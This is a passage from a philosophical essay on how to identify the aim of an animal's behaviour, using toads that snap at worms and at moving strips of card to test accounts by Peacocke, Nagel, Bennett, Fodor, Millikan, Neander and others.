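Peacocke's test shows that each snap was directed at something. If the worm had been further to the left, the first toad would have snapped further to the left, and the same goes for the second toad and the card. By this standard, the first toad snapped at a worm and the second at a piece of card. Both hit their targets, so neither made a mistake.

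The card fooled the second toad only if that toad was after prey. But counterfactuals about position do not support "it was after prey" over "it was after a small shape moving lengthwise". The worm is both the prey and the shape, so if it had been further to the left, the toad would have followed it there under either description.

Dretske's view is more useful because it takes into account why this pattern of firing causes a snap in toads. If the same history explains the connection in both animals, then the two toads behave in the same way. And if that history involves prey, we can say that both were engaged in catching prey and that one failed. We cannot tell from the two snaps whether the history involves prey rather than moving shapes, because that is a question about function.

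A defender of the narrow view can still deny that there was any mistake, and say only that both nervous systems worked perfectly and one toad got no food. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must give up the ordinary judgement that the second toad failed at what it was doing.

### How observers pick out targets

People rarely go through any of this before saying that a toad is after a worm. They seem to sort movements by target from a very early age. Butterfill describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach for one of two objects, such as a ball and a teddy bear. Once they were used to this, Woodward swapped the objects. The hand then either followed its old path and grasped the other object, or took a new path to the original one. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object. Psychologists usually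 treat longer looking as a sign that infants find an event new or surprising, so the infants apparently found a change of target more striking than a change of movement.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found something similar in 1995. They showed twelve-month-old infants a film in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, and then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it went straight to the large one, although only the jumping was familiar. Other infants, who had first watched the same jumps with no barrier in the way, looked equally long at both movements.

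Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), explain these results by what they call the teleological stance. The infant treats an end state, here touching the large circle, as the goal of the movement only if the movement is the most reasonable available way of reaching it given physical constraints such as the barrier. She need not think that the moving circle wants or believes anything. They compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

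Premack and Premack, responding to the 1995 experiment, reject the idea that infants judge how rational a movement is. They object that if only rational movements could have goals, nothing could pursue a goal irrationally. They think infants expect anything with a goal to have "motor competence", the ability to adjust its movements appropriately when circumstances change. In their own test, a black ball keeps heading for a red ball, which the experimenter then moves. An infant who has attributed a goal to the black ball should be surprised if it continues along its old path. They report from unpublished data that 11-month-old infants are surprised. They also admit that no theory predicts which paths will make an infant see a goal. For example, an infant might or might not attribute a goal to a ball that jumps much higher than the barrier or somersaults over it.

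Neither account requires infants to attribute beliefs or desires, but the evidence does not rule out that they do. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge this and suggest a further test, which nobody had tried when they wrote. Autistic children often have difficulty with tasks that involve attributing mental states, so if they could still pass the test with the circles, that would suggest that seeing a goal is a separate ability.

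Butterfill suggests that observers may sometimes identify the target of an action without identifying its full goal. Someone who notices a stranger with a knife may see whom the stranger is approaching before knowing whether he means to attack or to threaten. Butterfill cites a 2009 study by Gao and colleagues in which adults watched circles moving on a screen and had to detect whether one, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". They did better when the wolf approached the sheep more directly, and also when it faced the sheep. Butterfill thinks people probably pick up such cues through a largely visual process, without working out the best way to reach a goal.

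A hunting toad gives an observer many of the same cues as the circles in these films. But the circles were not pursuing anything, and the filmmakers set their paths. Conversely, the toads on apomorphine would have given an observer few cues before they snapped.

Butterfill says that an observer tracks a goal when some process in the observer depends non-accidentally on whether the action has that goal. This definition assumes that the action has or lacks the goal whether or not anyone is watching. If people are usually right about which animals are hunting, their impression that a toad is after a worm is some evidence that it is. But the toad would be after the worm even if nobody saw it, so its aim must depend on facts about the toad and its surroundings.

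## Systematic relations: the pattern of behaviour that shows an aim

We can look for such facts in how the toad's behaviour varies with its circumstances. In a passage reprinted in *Without Miracles*, the psychologist William James compares a frog at the bottom of a jar of water with air bubbles in the jar. Both go straight up. If someone turns another jar full of water upside down over them, the bubbles stay pressed against the glass, but the frog searches until it finds a way round the rim. James draws the same contrast between iron filings near a magnet and Romeo on his way to Juliet. Romeo has a fixed end and will climb a wall if necessary to reach it, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the magnet.

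Let G be an outcome, such as the toad's having a worm in its mouth, and let C be a range of circumstances, such as the places where the worm might be. A system is directed at G over C if, for each circumstance c in C, it produces a movement m(c) that brings about G in c, and m(c) changes as c changes. A mousetrap may kill a mouse whichever side it comes from, but the trap makes the same movement every time, so it does not meet the second condition.

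On this definition, a system has an aim only relative to a range of circumstances. Toads usually ignore stationary objects, so the range over which they are directed at catching worms includes moving worms but excludes most stationary ones.

Philosophers usually describe the pattern by two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby defines in *Teleology*. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it makes up for changes that would otherwise stop it from reaching the goal. A toad shows plasticity when it turns left for one worm and right for another. It shows persistence when it turns again because the worm has crawled on by the end of the first turn. The definition above also covers persistence if we count a change partway through the hunt as a new circumstance.

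### From torpedoes to kidneys

The first influential version of this idea came from military engineering. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They failed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a system's present state and its goal.

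*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no such final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random, so the purpose does not belong to the gun. The paper describes a target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, as purposeful in itself.

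Rosenblueth and colleagues also explained how such a machine works, through what they called negative feedback. The size of the machine's error controls what it does next. If the torpedo is pointing ten degrees to the left of a ship, this error turns its rudder to the right, and the rudder straightens as the error shrinks. If the machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots by more each time and misses. They likened this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

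The biologist E. S. Russell worked along similar lines but without drawing on engineering. One of his rules for goal-directed activity, given in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, credits the concept of plasticity to a 1947 paper by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Braithwaite was interested in how many different environmental conditions a system could cope with, a question we can ask whether or not the system uses feedback.

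In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff defined the pattern by what a system would do if its circumstances were different. He wanted an account that applied equally to people, to organisms without intentions and to machines.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the most formal version in 1961. Suppose a system is in state G, and one of its parts changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel calls this a primary variation. The system is directed at G if the other parts change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, repeats Nagel's example of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent water. If someone drinks a lot, the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust. For Nagel, the more kinds of variation a system can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

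Nagel designed his analysis to avoid mentioning purposes. He thought a biologist who says the kidneys work to keep the blood's water content steady could say the same thing by listing the parts and their changes. The biologist mentions the goal only to draw attention to how the process ends.

### The toad, the marble and the thermostat

The table applies the definition to a hungry toad. The outcome G is that the toad has a worm in its mouth.

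| Circumstance, c | Movement, m(c) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worm 40 degrees to the left, 20 cm away | Turns about 40 degrees left, walks up, snaps | Worm in mouth |
| Worm straight ahead, within reach | Snaps without turning or walking | Worm in mouth |
| Worm behind a barrier | Walks round the end of the barrier, at first away from the worm, then snaps | Worm in mouth |
| No worm | Makes no prey-catching movement | Nothing caught |

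Real toads are less consistent than this, and they sometimes miss. But the first three rows show why m(c) has to change. If the toad snapped at once when the worm was 20 centimetres away to the left, its tongue would hit empty air. The last row lies outside C, because no movement will catch a worm that is not there. It still helps to distinguish this toad from one that catches some worms by snapping all day in every direction.

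A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit also meets the definition. It keeps the heating on longer on a cold night than on a mild one, and the room stays at about 68 degrees either way. Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl meets the definition too. It rolls right if we release it on the left and left if we release it on the right, and in both cases it ends up at the bottom.

Few people want to say that a marble is trying to reach the bottom of the bowl, and critics saw this problem early. Richard Taylor replied to the 1943 paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and Tugby traces a similar example to him, in which a gust of wind disturbs a pendulum and it swings back to its lowest point.

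We could accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. It reaches the bottom from different starting points inside the bowl, but does not return once it is out on the table. Tugby suggests that this reply is better than philosophers have usually thought, and notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener later counted even a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that goal-directed behaviour in general has its source in spatial fields outside the thing that moves. On a view like theirs, the marble could still be goal-directed even though the bowl alone guides it.

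Nagel preferred to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables that compensate for each other be independent, meaning that no law of nature fixes one given the other. He illustrated this with the governor of a steam engine, which reduces the supply of steam when the engine runs too fast. Its arms spread as the engine speeds up, but only because someone has connected them to the engine. If we disconnect them, any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed. We cannot do the same with the marble's distance from the bottom and the force that pushes it back, because the laws of motion fix both.

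Other philosophers require negative feedback instead. Tugby points out that the two conditions probably go together, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose variables are not independent. The thermostat meets both, since it affects the temperature that its sensor measures.

The toad easily meets Nagel's condition. No law of nature makes a toad face a worm, and a sleeping toad may face any direction while a worm crawls past. So whichever reply we choose, the marble is no reason to deny that the toad has an aim. If we choose the first, though, having an aim is a much more modest property than it sounds.

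### A strike without correction

The feedback condition causes trouble for the toad at a different point, the snap itself, which is ballistic. Rosenblueth and colleagues used almost the same example. They wrote that a frog strikes at a fly so fast that signals from its eye could hardly reach its muscles in time to change the strike.

Their paper is not quite consistent about what follows. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also have a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, and they put the frog in it. They require signals from the goal only "at some time", and the frog gets its signal before it strikes, so we can reconcile the two claims.

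Braithwaite's approach deals with the snap more simply. A snap that the toad aims beforehand is plastic, because the toad would have aimed it elsewhere if the worm had been elsewhere. It is not persistent, because nothing can correct it once it has started. The hunt as a whole is both plastic and persistent, since a toad that misses can turn and snap again. If we required feedback within each movement, we would have to say that the toad has an aim during the rest of the hunt but not during the snap.

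### Aiming at something absent

The definition requires the system to bring about G, but animals often fail, and sometimes they could not have succeeded. Okasha mentions a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched, even though the stream has dried up. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. Even if the dog never gets out, it seems obvious that getting out was its goal. The toad with the strip of card is in a similar position, since no movement it could make would put a worm in its mouth. Such cases are a particular problem for theories that rely on feedback, because the toad cannot receive signals from a worm that does not exist.

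The natural reply is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If the door had opened, the dog would have left. If a worm had been where the card was, the toad would have caught it. On this view, the aim belongs to the whole pattern of behaviour, and a single failed attempt has an aim because it is part of that pattern.

Tugby raises three difficulties for this reply:

- The dog might put its nose out, find that it is freezing, and stay in the cave. It would then be false that the dog would leave if the door opened, although leaving was its goal when it pawed.
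- We could say that the dog would leave provided that its goal did not change, or provided that conditions were ideal. But the first proviso mentions goals, which is what we were trying to explain, and we can't tell which conditions are ideal until we know what the dog wants.
- Something must make it true that the dog would leave. If that something is the dog's goal, the account is circular.

These difficulties are serious for the dog but less so for the toad, because biologists know so much about toads. They can state the conditions under which toads hunt without mentioning what toads are after: the toad has not eaten for some time, nobody has drugged it, and it is not the mating season. They can also identify much of what makes it true that the toad would have turned further if the worm had been further round, including the map in the toad's tectum and the cells that receive signals from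 it. An account of aims that doesn't mention purpose may therefore work for toads even if it fails for dogs.

Okasha thinks it would be better to look for an inner state that represents the goal than to rely on behaviour. Frederick Adams proposed something similar for the thermostat, whose dial would represent the temperature it is set to reach. For the toad, we would have to settle what its inner states represent before we could say what its aim was, and philosophers disagree even more about what those states represent than about the aim.

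Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes are a harder case than the toad with the card. Their strikes still varied systematically with the fly's position, but they reliably reached the empty place on the opposite side, so according to the definition the frogs were aiming at that empty place. Moving the fly would not change this result, because the frog would miss it in the new place too. Most of us would say that the frogs were trying to catch flies and kept failing. If we are right, it must be because of something other than how they behaved after the operation, perhaps how they behaved before it or what their visual system is for.

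### Bennett's single-mechanism test

Jonathan Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, thought that such a pattern was not enough to justify talk of goals. He was responding to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had encouraged biologists to interpret animals as if they were rational agents. Bennett wanted a stricter rule for when biologists may do so.

Bennett first points out that no animal always does what would get it what it wants. He could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would go hungry, because it could not know about his decision. So we should expect an animal to make the movement that leads to G only when the animal somehow registers that the movement leads to G. In the definition above, C should therefore contain only circumstances whose relevant features the animal can detect.

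Bennett's main proposal is about competition between explanations. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Then we discover that it contracts certain muscles whenever it smells a certain chemical, and that this covers every case we had seen. Bennett says that we should stop attributing the goal, because the explanation in terms of chemicals and muscles is more basic and explains the same behaviour. To find out whether the animal does have the goal, we have to give it signs of leopards other than the smell, and arrange things so that it needs some other movement to escape. If it still gets away from leopards, the goal unites cases that the rule about smell and muscles does not.

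In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett explains why a thermostat fails this test. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but we can also describe everything it does by saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. An animal that runs, digs, climbs and swims to get food, in response to various sights, smells and sounds, passes easily because no single mechanism is likely to explain all of that behaviour.

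Peacocke objected that on this view, an animal with only one way of catching flies could not have the goal of catching them. Bennett replies that this depends on what "one way" means. If one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, he accepts that the animal has no such goal. If the animal makes the same movement in response to many different kinds of evidence, it passes the test. Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its goals when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that whether the animal has a goal depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it.

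Bennett discusses a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. If a simple mechanism links the position of the fly to the direction of the tongue, he expects thoughtful people to say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He allows such a mechanism to have a few adjustable settings, so a toad that turns 40 degrees for one worm and 20 degrees for another counts as using one mechanism with two settings. Bennett does not discuss toads, but if we consider only the turn and the snap, the toad is in much the same position as the chameleon and probably fails.

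The case for attributing aims to the toad is stronger if we count more of its behaviour. Turning, walking and snapping use different muscles, and toads also wait in ambush, go round fences and learn to refuse bees. But if Ingle is right, the map that directs an ordinary turn also produces the detour round a fence. And almost every hunt starts when the toad sees a small moving thing, so there is little of the variety of evidence that Bennett looks for. Bennett accepts that many cases fall in between, and says that talk of goals in those cases is "permissible but not very good", which seems about right for the toad.

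It would be a mistake to conclude that the toad only half has an aim.

Bennett says that when a single mechanism covers the same cases, the description in terms of a goal is false. But a thermostat does keep a room near 68 degrees in all sorts of weather, and its switch explains how. His test is more convincing as a way to decide when a goal is worth mentioning than as a way to decide whether there is one.

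### Detecting and tracking

The philosopher Kim Sterelny drew a related distinction in 2003, based on the number of cues an animal uses. An animal with a simple detection system responds to one cue for something that matters to it, while an animal capable of robust tracking can use several, so it copes when one is missing or misleading. Sterelny regarded detection as the simpler ability, from which more flexible kinds of agency evolved.

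Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that this evolutionary story is implausible because even very simple organisms, such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*, respond to several features of their surroundings at once. These features often pull an organism in different directions, and it moves towards the best place overall. This is good evidence against the idea that simple animals are bundles of separate switches, but it does not show that they track anything robustly, since weighing light against some other need is different from having two ways of telling where the light is.

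Toads seem much better at tracking where their target is than what it is. They have several ways of judging how far away a worm is, and can do so with only one eye. But they rely on so few features to identify a worm that a strip of card can mislead them.

### One pattern, several targets

This unevenness matters when we try to identify the toad's target. If C contains only gardens where live worms are the only small things that move lengthwise, every catch is both prey and a moving shape, and we cannot use the definition to tell which of the two is the target.

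We might hope to tell whether the toad's target is prey or small moving shapes by widening C to include Ewert's laboratory. There the toad snaps at card as well as at worms, so it still hits small moving shapes but no longer reliably gets prey. If the target is whatever the toad reaches over the widest range of circumstances, then the target is the shape.

Larry Wright used this method on freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He wrote that experiments with artificial lights show that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, although the benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be safety from predators, but he agrees that a behaviour's goal can differ from its benefit. Ewert's card plays the same role for the toad as the artificial light does for the plankton. If Wright's method is sound, we should say that toads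 aim at moving shapes and that food is a benefit of this behaviour rather than its goal.

Learning in toads counts against this to some extent, since a toad that has learned to refuse bumblebees is responding to more than a moving shape. But the refusal is equally consistent with the toad being after food and with its being after small moving things that have not hurt it.

The toad's movements show that its snap has an aim, but they don't show whether the target is prey or a moving shape. The toad snaps at card as regularly as at worms, and its movements are the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the target is prey therefore has to explain why the successes with worms count for more than the snaps at card. To settle what the target is, we have to ask why toads have a mechanism that makes them snap at such things.

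## Functional relations: why the worm and not the moving stripe

Where toads live, most small things that move lengthwise are animals that a toad can eat. So the snapping mechanism has mostly responded to things that were elongated, moving and nourishing, and many of them were worms. We could say that the mechanism is for catching worms, catching prey, getting food or hitting moving stripes, and each description would fit the toad's ordinary life about equally well.

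One way to choose between them is to ask why we say that a heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, when it does both. If we can explain this without supposing that somebody designed hearts, we may be able to work out what the toad's snap is for in the same way.

### Selected functions

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they thump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Wright later accepted. A man's grip on a pole lets an electric current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. On Wright's formula, the function of his grip is therefore to let electricity run through him.

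Later philosophers avoided such cases by specifying that natural selection must link the effect to the presence of the trait. Karen Neander gave a definition of this kind for physiology in 1991. An organism's trait X has the function of doing Z if:

1. traits of the same type did Z in the organism's ancestors;
2. doing Z added to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on genes, including the copies carried by relatives;
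3. this led natural selection to favour the genes that produce X.

An effect that meets these conditions is the trait's selected function. A trait can have a selected function it cannot perform. For example, a diseased pineal gland that secretes nothing still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, because the glands of its owner's ancestors secreted it. Calling the gland defective in this sense compares it with those ancestral glands and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

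Traits can also lose their functions. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs helped them to fly, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore base a trait's function only on recent selection, which includes the continual removal of harmful mutations.

Toads whose brains made them snap at small, elongated moving things presumably left more offspring than toads that ignored such things, because snapping got them food. So the selected function of the toad's mechanism seems to be to get food or catch prey.

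### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that we are not entitled to this conclusion. He discussed frogs and flies, but his argument applies equally to toads:

1. Suppose that in the ancestral habitat, every small thing that moved lengthwise was prey.
2. A toad that snapped at prey and a toad that snapped at small things moving lengthwise would then have snapped on the same occasions, eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring.
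3. Natural selection could not have favoured one over the other.
4. If functions depend only on natural selection, there is no fact about which of the two the mechanism is for.

Fodor argues that explanations by natural selection, like sentences with "caught" in the substitution test, stay true when we replace one description with another that is true of the same things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this point to concepts, arguing that if a frog's behaviour is a reason to credit it with the concept of a fly, it is an equally good reason to credit it with the concept of a small, dark, flying thing. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) reports that the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin use Fodor's point to argue that biology cannot explain mental content at all.

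Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. Bergman (2021) distinguishes it from the problem of a theory that gives a definite but implausible answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* points out that people are reluctant to accept that there is no answer, even when they disagree about whether some nerve cell represents prey, an insect or a black dot.

According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), the most common reply relies on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober described a toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of trays with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The shaking selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, since they would have fallen through whatever their colour. Two properties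 can therefore always occur together even though only one is responsible for the result.

If nourishment is like the size of the balls and the toad's moving shapes are like the colour green, Fodor's third step fails. But Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths objected in 1995 that the shape, unlike the colour, helped to produce the benefit. Ancestral toads needed their prey to move, or they would not have snapped, and to be digestible, or they would have gained nothing by snapping. Goode and Griffiths concluded that the two descriptions of the function are compatible, and that it is a mistake to use Sober's distinction to choose between them.

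### Food or moving shape

Several philosophers have tried to choose in another way. They defend versions of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive a state's content from biological functions. They ask about content, but some of their reasoning also applies to aims.

Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of a signal, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving has helped beavers survive when danger was nearby. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* treats the alarm calls of monkeys in the same way. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help them survive, which is when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively.

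The consumer of the signal in the toad's brain is the system that makes the toad snap and swallow. Millikan considers the past occasions when such systems helped toads survive, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for them to do so. There had to be food where the toad snapped. A moving shape without food in it would not have helped the toad survive, so the signal means that there is food there.

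One objection is that many other things also had to be true. There had to be oxygen and gravity, and it helped if the food was free of infection and no crow was nearby. Millikan replies that only conditions that normally vary with the signal belong to its content. This rules out oxygen and gravity, but it is less clear that it rules out the absence of a crow.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is harder to answer. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the brain state means that there are no snorf here, because the absence of snorf made climbing useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if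 someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to it. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that a state need not represent the property that causes it. Nourishment is invisible, so if animals could represent only what affects their senses, a tortoise could never think of anything as food.

*How Frogs See the World* proposes judging a theory of content by whether the contents it assigns fit our best scientific explanations of behaviour, rather than by intuitions about imaginary animals. By this standard, Millikan's theory does badly on the frog, because the content it assigns includes being frog food but leaves out being small, dark and moving.

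Neander draws the opposite conclusion from Millikan because she considers the function of the detecting system rather than that of the consumer. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), she holds that a perceptual state represents whatever in the animal's surroundings it has the function of reliably responding to. In the toad, that state is the firing of its T5.2 cells. A worm's length and movement affect the light that reaches the toad's eye, but its nutritional value does not, so Neander holds that the firing represents a moving wormlike stimulus. Egan explains that "prey" only loosely matches what these cells respond to, since they do not fire at prey that doesn't look and move in the right way. Egan thinks Neander's argument should settle the dispute among supporters of teleosemantics.

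On Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at a piece of card has not misrepresented anything, because the card is a moving wormlike stimulus. This is an obvious difficulty, since we wanted to say that the card fooled a healthy toad. Neander can still call some other errors misrepresentations. For example, when Ewert damaged a toad's pretectum, its T5.2 cell began to fire at the crosswise strip.

The best reply on Neander's behalf is that the toad sees correctly but is mistaken in snapping. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the sensor has responded correctly to smoke particles, but the alarm is meant to warn people about fires, and there is no fire. Similarly, the toad's T5.2 cells may represent a moving shape while the snap they set off is aimed at food. Neander would then be right about the content of the cells' activity, and we could still use Millikan's reasoning about the consumer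 to identify the aim of the behaviour.

In Fred Dretske's theory, a state indicates a condition if, under normal circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began to press the buttons too, a ring would no longer indicate that a person was there. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, meaning whatever natural selection or learning recruited it to indicate.

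Dretske himself saw a problem with this. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads them down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, in which case they indicated it wrongly, or that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. We have the same choice when we describe the toad with the card.

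In 1986 Dretske suggested that only animals that can learn have states with a definite content. An animal that can keep learning new signs of food has no fixed list of signs, so food is the only thing its state could have the function of indicating throughout. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies. Dretske's proposal also does little to settle the content of toads' states, because their preference for the worm configuration is innate. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

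Dretske's strict definition of indication raises another difficulty in the toad's case. If ancestral toads sometimes snapped at windblown twigs, then the firing of their T5.2 cells did not guarantee that prey was present, so selection cannot have recruited the cells to indicate prey. The cells may not indicate even the moving shape, since Ewert found that they respond to it preferentially but not exclusively. Dretske could reply that indication holds only in suitable circumstances, which would exclude windy days. But he would then have to say which circumstances are suitable without first assuming what the cells are for.

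### Worms, prey or food

Lipski argues that what the toad's nerve cells respond to limits what its target could be, but does not settle it. The target must be something that usually takes the form of a small elongated object moving lengthwise. If every such object were a target, though, we could never trick the toad, because any decoy that worked would itself be a target. To narrow the target further, Lipski turns to the toad's history and asks why toads have this sensitivity. He answers that actual prey has continued to be present in their environment, and that responding to this shape there lets toads catch that prey efficiently.

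Lipski writes "worms" in some places and "prey" in others, but his two conditions do not support both equally. We can see this by imagining different histories for toads:

- If there had been no worms but plenty of beetles, woodlice and millipedes, snapping at small moving things would still have fed toads. A particular worm can be what a toad is after on a particular evening, but the mechanism is not for catching worms as such.
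- If all these animals had been there but toads could not digest them, snapping would have been a waste of effort. So it was not enough for the objects to be small and moving.
- Dead beetles would have been nourishing too. But toads usually ignore things that keep still, so dead beetles cannot explain why toads respond to movement. "Food" is therefore too broad.

The best description of the toad's target is prey, meaning small moving animals that it can eat. The target might instead be small moving food, and the history of toads makes the two hard to tell apart because food that moved was nearly always alive. The descriptions differ when a keeper dangles a strip of meat and the toad snaps at it. Most of us would probably count that snap as a success, which slightly favours "small moving food".

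Lipski's approach answers part of Fodor's objection. Even if prey and moving shapes always occurred together, we can ask what would have happened if one had occurred without the other, and nourishment then turns out to matter. Goode and Griffiths would point out that movement matters too. But movement triggered the snap, while nourishment was what toads gained from it. Since a target is what behaviour is directed towards, not what triggers it, we have a reason to identify it by the property that made reaching it worthwhile.

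This reason is weaker in other cases. If we always identified an animal's target by the benefit, we would have to say that Wright's plankton are after oxygen or safety, although they move to keep the light constant, and that the kimu are after places without snorf. These conclusions are hard to accept because the benefit comes from something other than what the animal moves towards. The toad benefits from the object its tongue hits, so it is much more natural to say that it is after that object as food.

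### Snapping at the wrong thing

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Whenever a piece of card made the toad's cells fire, card would be one of the things the firing represented. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a similar puzzle for theories on which a signal carries information only if it guarantees what it is about. Appealing to functions solves the puzzle, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

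A tracking process can fail without being broken. Mann and Pain give the example of car headlights that come on automatically when it gets dark. The process that tracks the light may signal darkness in daylight or miss it at dusk. The toad with the card makes the first kind of error, a false positive, and a toad that ignores a motionless worm makes the second, a false negative. In both cases the toad's nerve cells may be working as they always have.

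Selected functions also explain what was wrong with the strikes of Sperry's frogs, which we could not learn from the pattern of their behaviour. Frogs' visual systems have the selected function of guiding the tongue to prey, and an operation does not change that history of selection, so the frogs were trying to catch flies and missing.

A simple calculation shows how often a mechanism can fail while still being worth having. Let p be the chance that a small moving object is prey, b the gain from snapping at prey, and c the cost of a wasted snap, such as lost energy or a greater risk of being seen by a predator. If the toad does nothing, it gains and loses nothing. If it snaps, its average gain is

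pb − (1 − p)c

This is greater than zero when p is greater than c/(b + c). The numbers in the table are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Gain, b | Cost, c | Snapping pays if the chance of prey is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry toad among harmless objects | 10 | 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Toad that has nearly eaten its fill | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Hungry toad that risks a bad sting | 10 | 30 | 3 in 4 |

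Suppose a hungry toad meets 100 harmless objects, of which 20 are prey. If it snaps at all of them, it gains 200 units from the prey and loses 160 on the rest, so it is 40 units better off even though four out of five snaps were mistakes. Selection could favour a mechanism like this even if it was never reliable. Millikan makes the same point about sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although nearly all fail.

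Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 objects are prey. The toad gains 100, loses 180, and would do better not to snap, though it hits just as many moving shapes as before. So whether selection would keep the mechanism depends on how many of the shapes are prey. The calculation assumes that food is what benefits toads, which nobody disputes, and it shows why hitting shapes alone does not keep the mechanism in existence.

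Mistakes like these are possible whenever the trigger differs from the target. Lipski quotes the psychologists Michael Zehetleitner and Felix Schönbrodt, who could think of only one case in which trigger and target are the same. Organisms that live by photosynthesis move towards light, which is both what they detect and what they need.

### A toad without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. A toad produced in the same way would turn towards worms, walk round fences and snap, just as other toads do. But selected functions depend on the past, and this toad would have no ancestors, so its organs would have none.

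In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) explains why many philosophers accept this. Suppose Lalor has a heart attack, and at that moment a copy of him appears, gripping its chest in the same way. Lalor's heart is failing to do what hearts are for, but the copy's "heart" has no function, so it isn't failing at anything. We think otherwise only because it looks so much like a human heart. By the same reasoning, a swamp toad that snaps at a piece of card has not made a mistake.

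Critics find it hard to believe that Swampman, who talks and laughs like anyone else, has no thoughts. Millikan and Papineau reply that they are offering a theory of how minds work in nature, not an analysis of what we ordinarily mean, and that intuitions about impossible-sounding coincidences are poor evidence against it. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle a more general worry about history. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) presents Mark Bickhard's objection that past selection lies outside the animal and so cannot play a causal role within it. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether teleosemantics uses an animal's evolution to explain its present state, which many writers consider a fallacy. He argues that such theories need to analyse the present properties that make a system intentional, as well as its history.

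The history need not be evolutionary. Papineau allows functions that come from learning, and Dretske allows functions that come from conditioning. Justin Garson thinks it could be enough for the brain to keep some connections and lose others. This would explain the toads that learned to snap at a keeper's hand. Their ancestors never got mealworms from people, but these toads kept snapping at the hand because doing so brought them food, so getting food is the learned function of the response.

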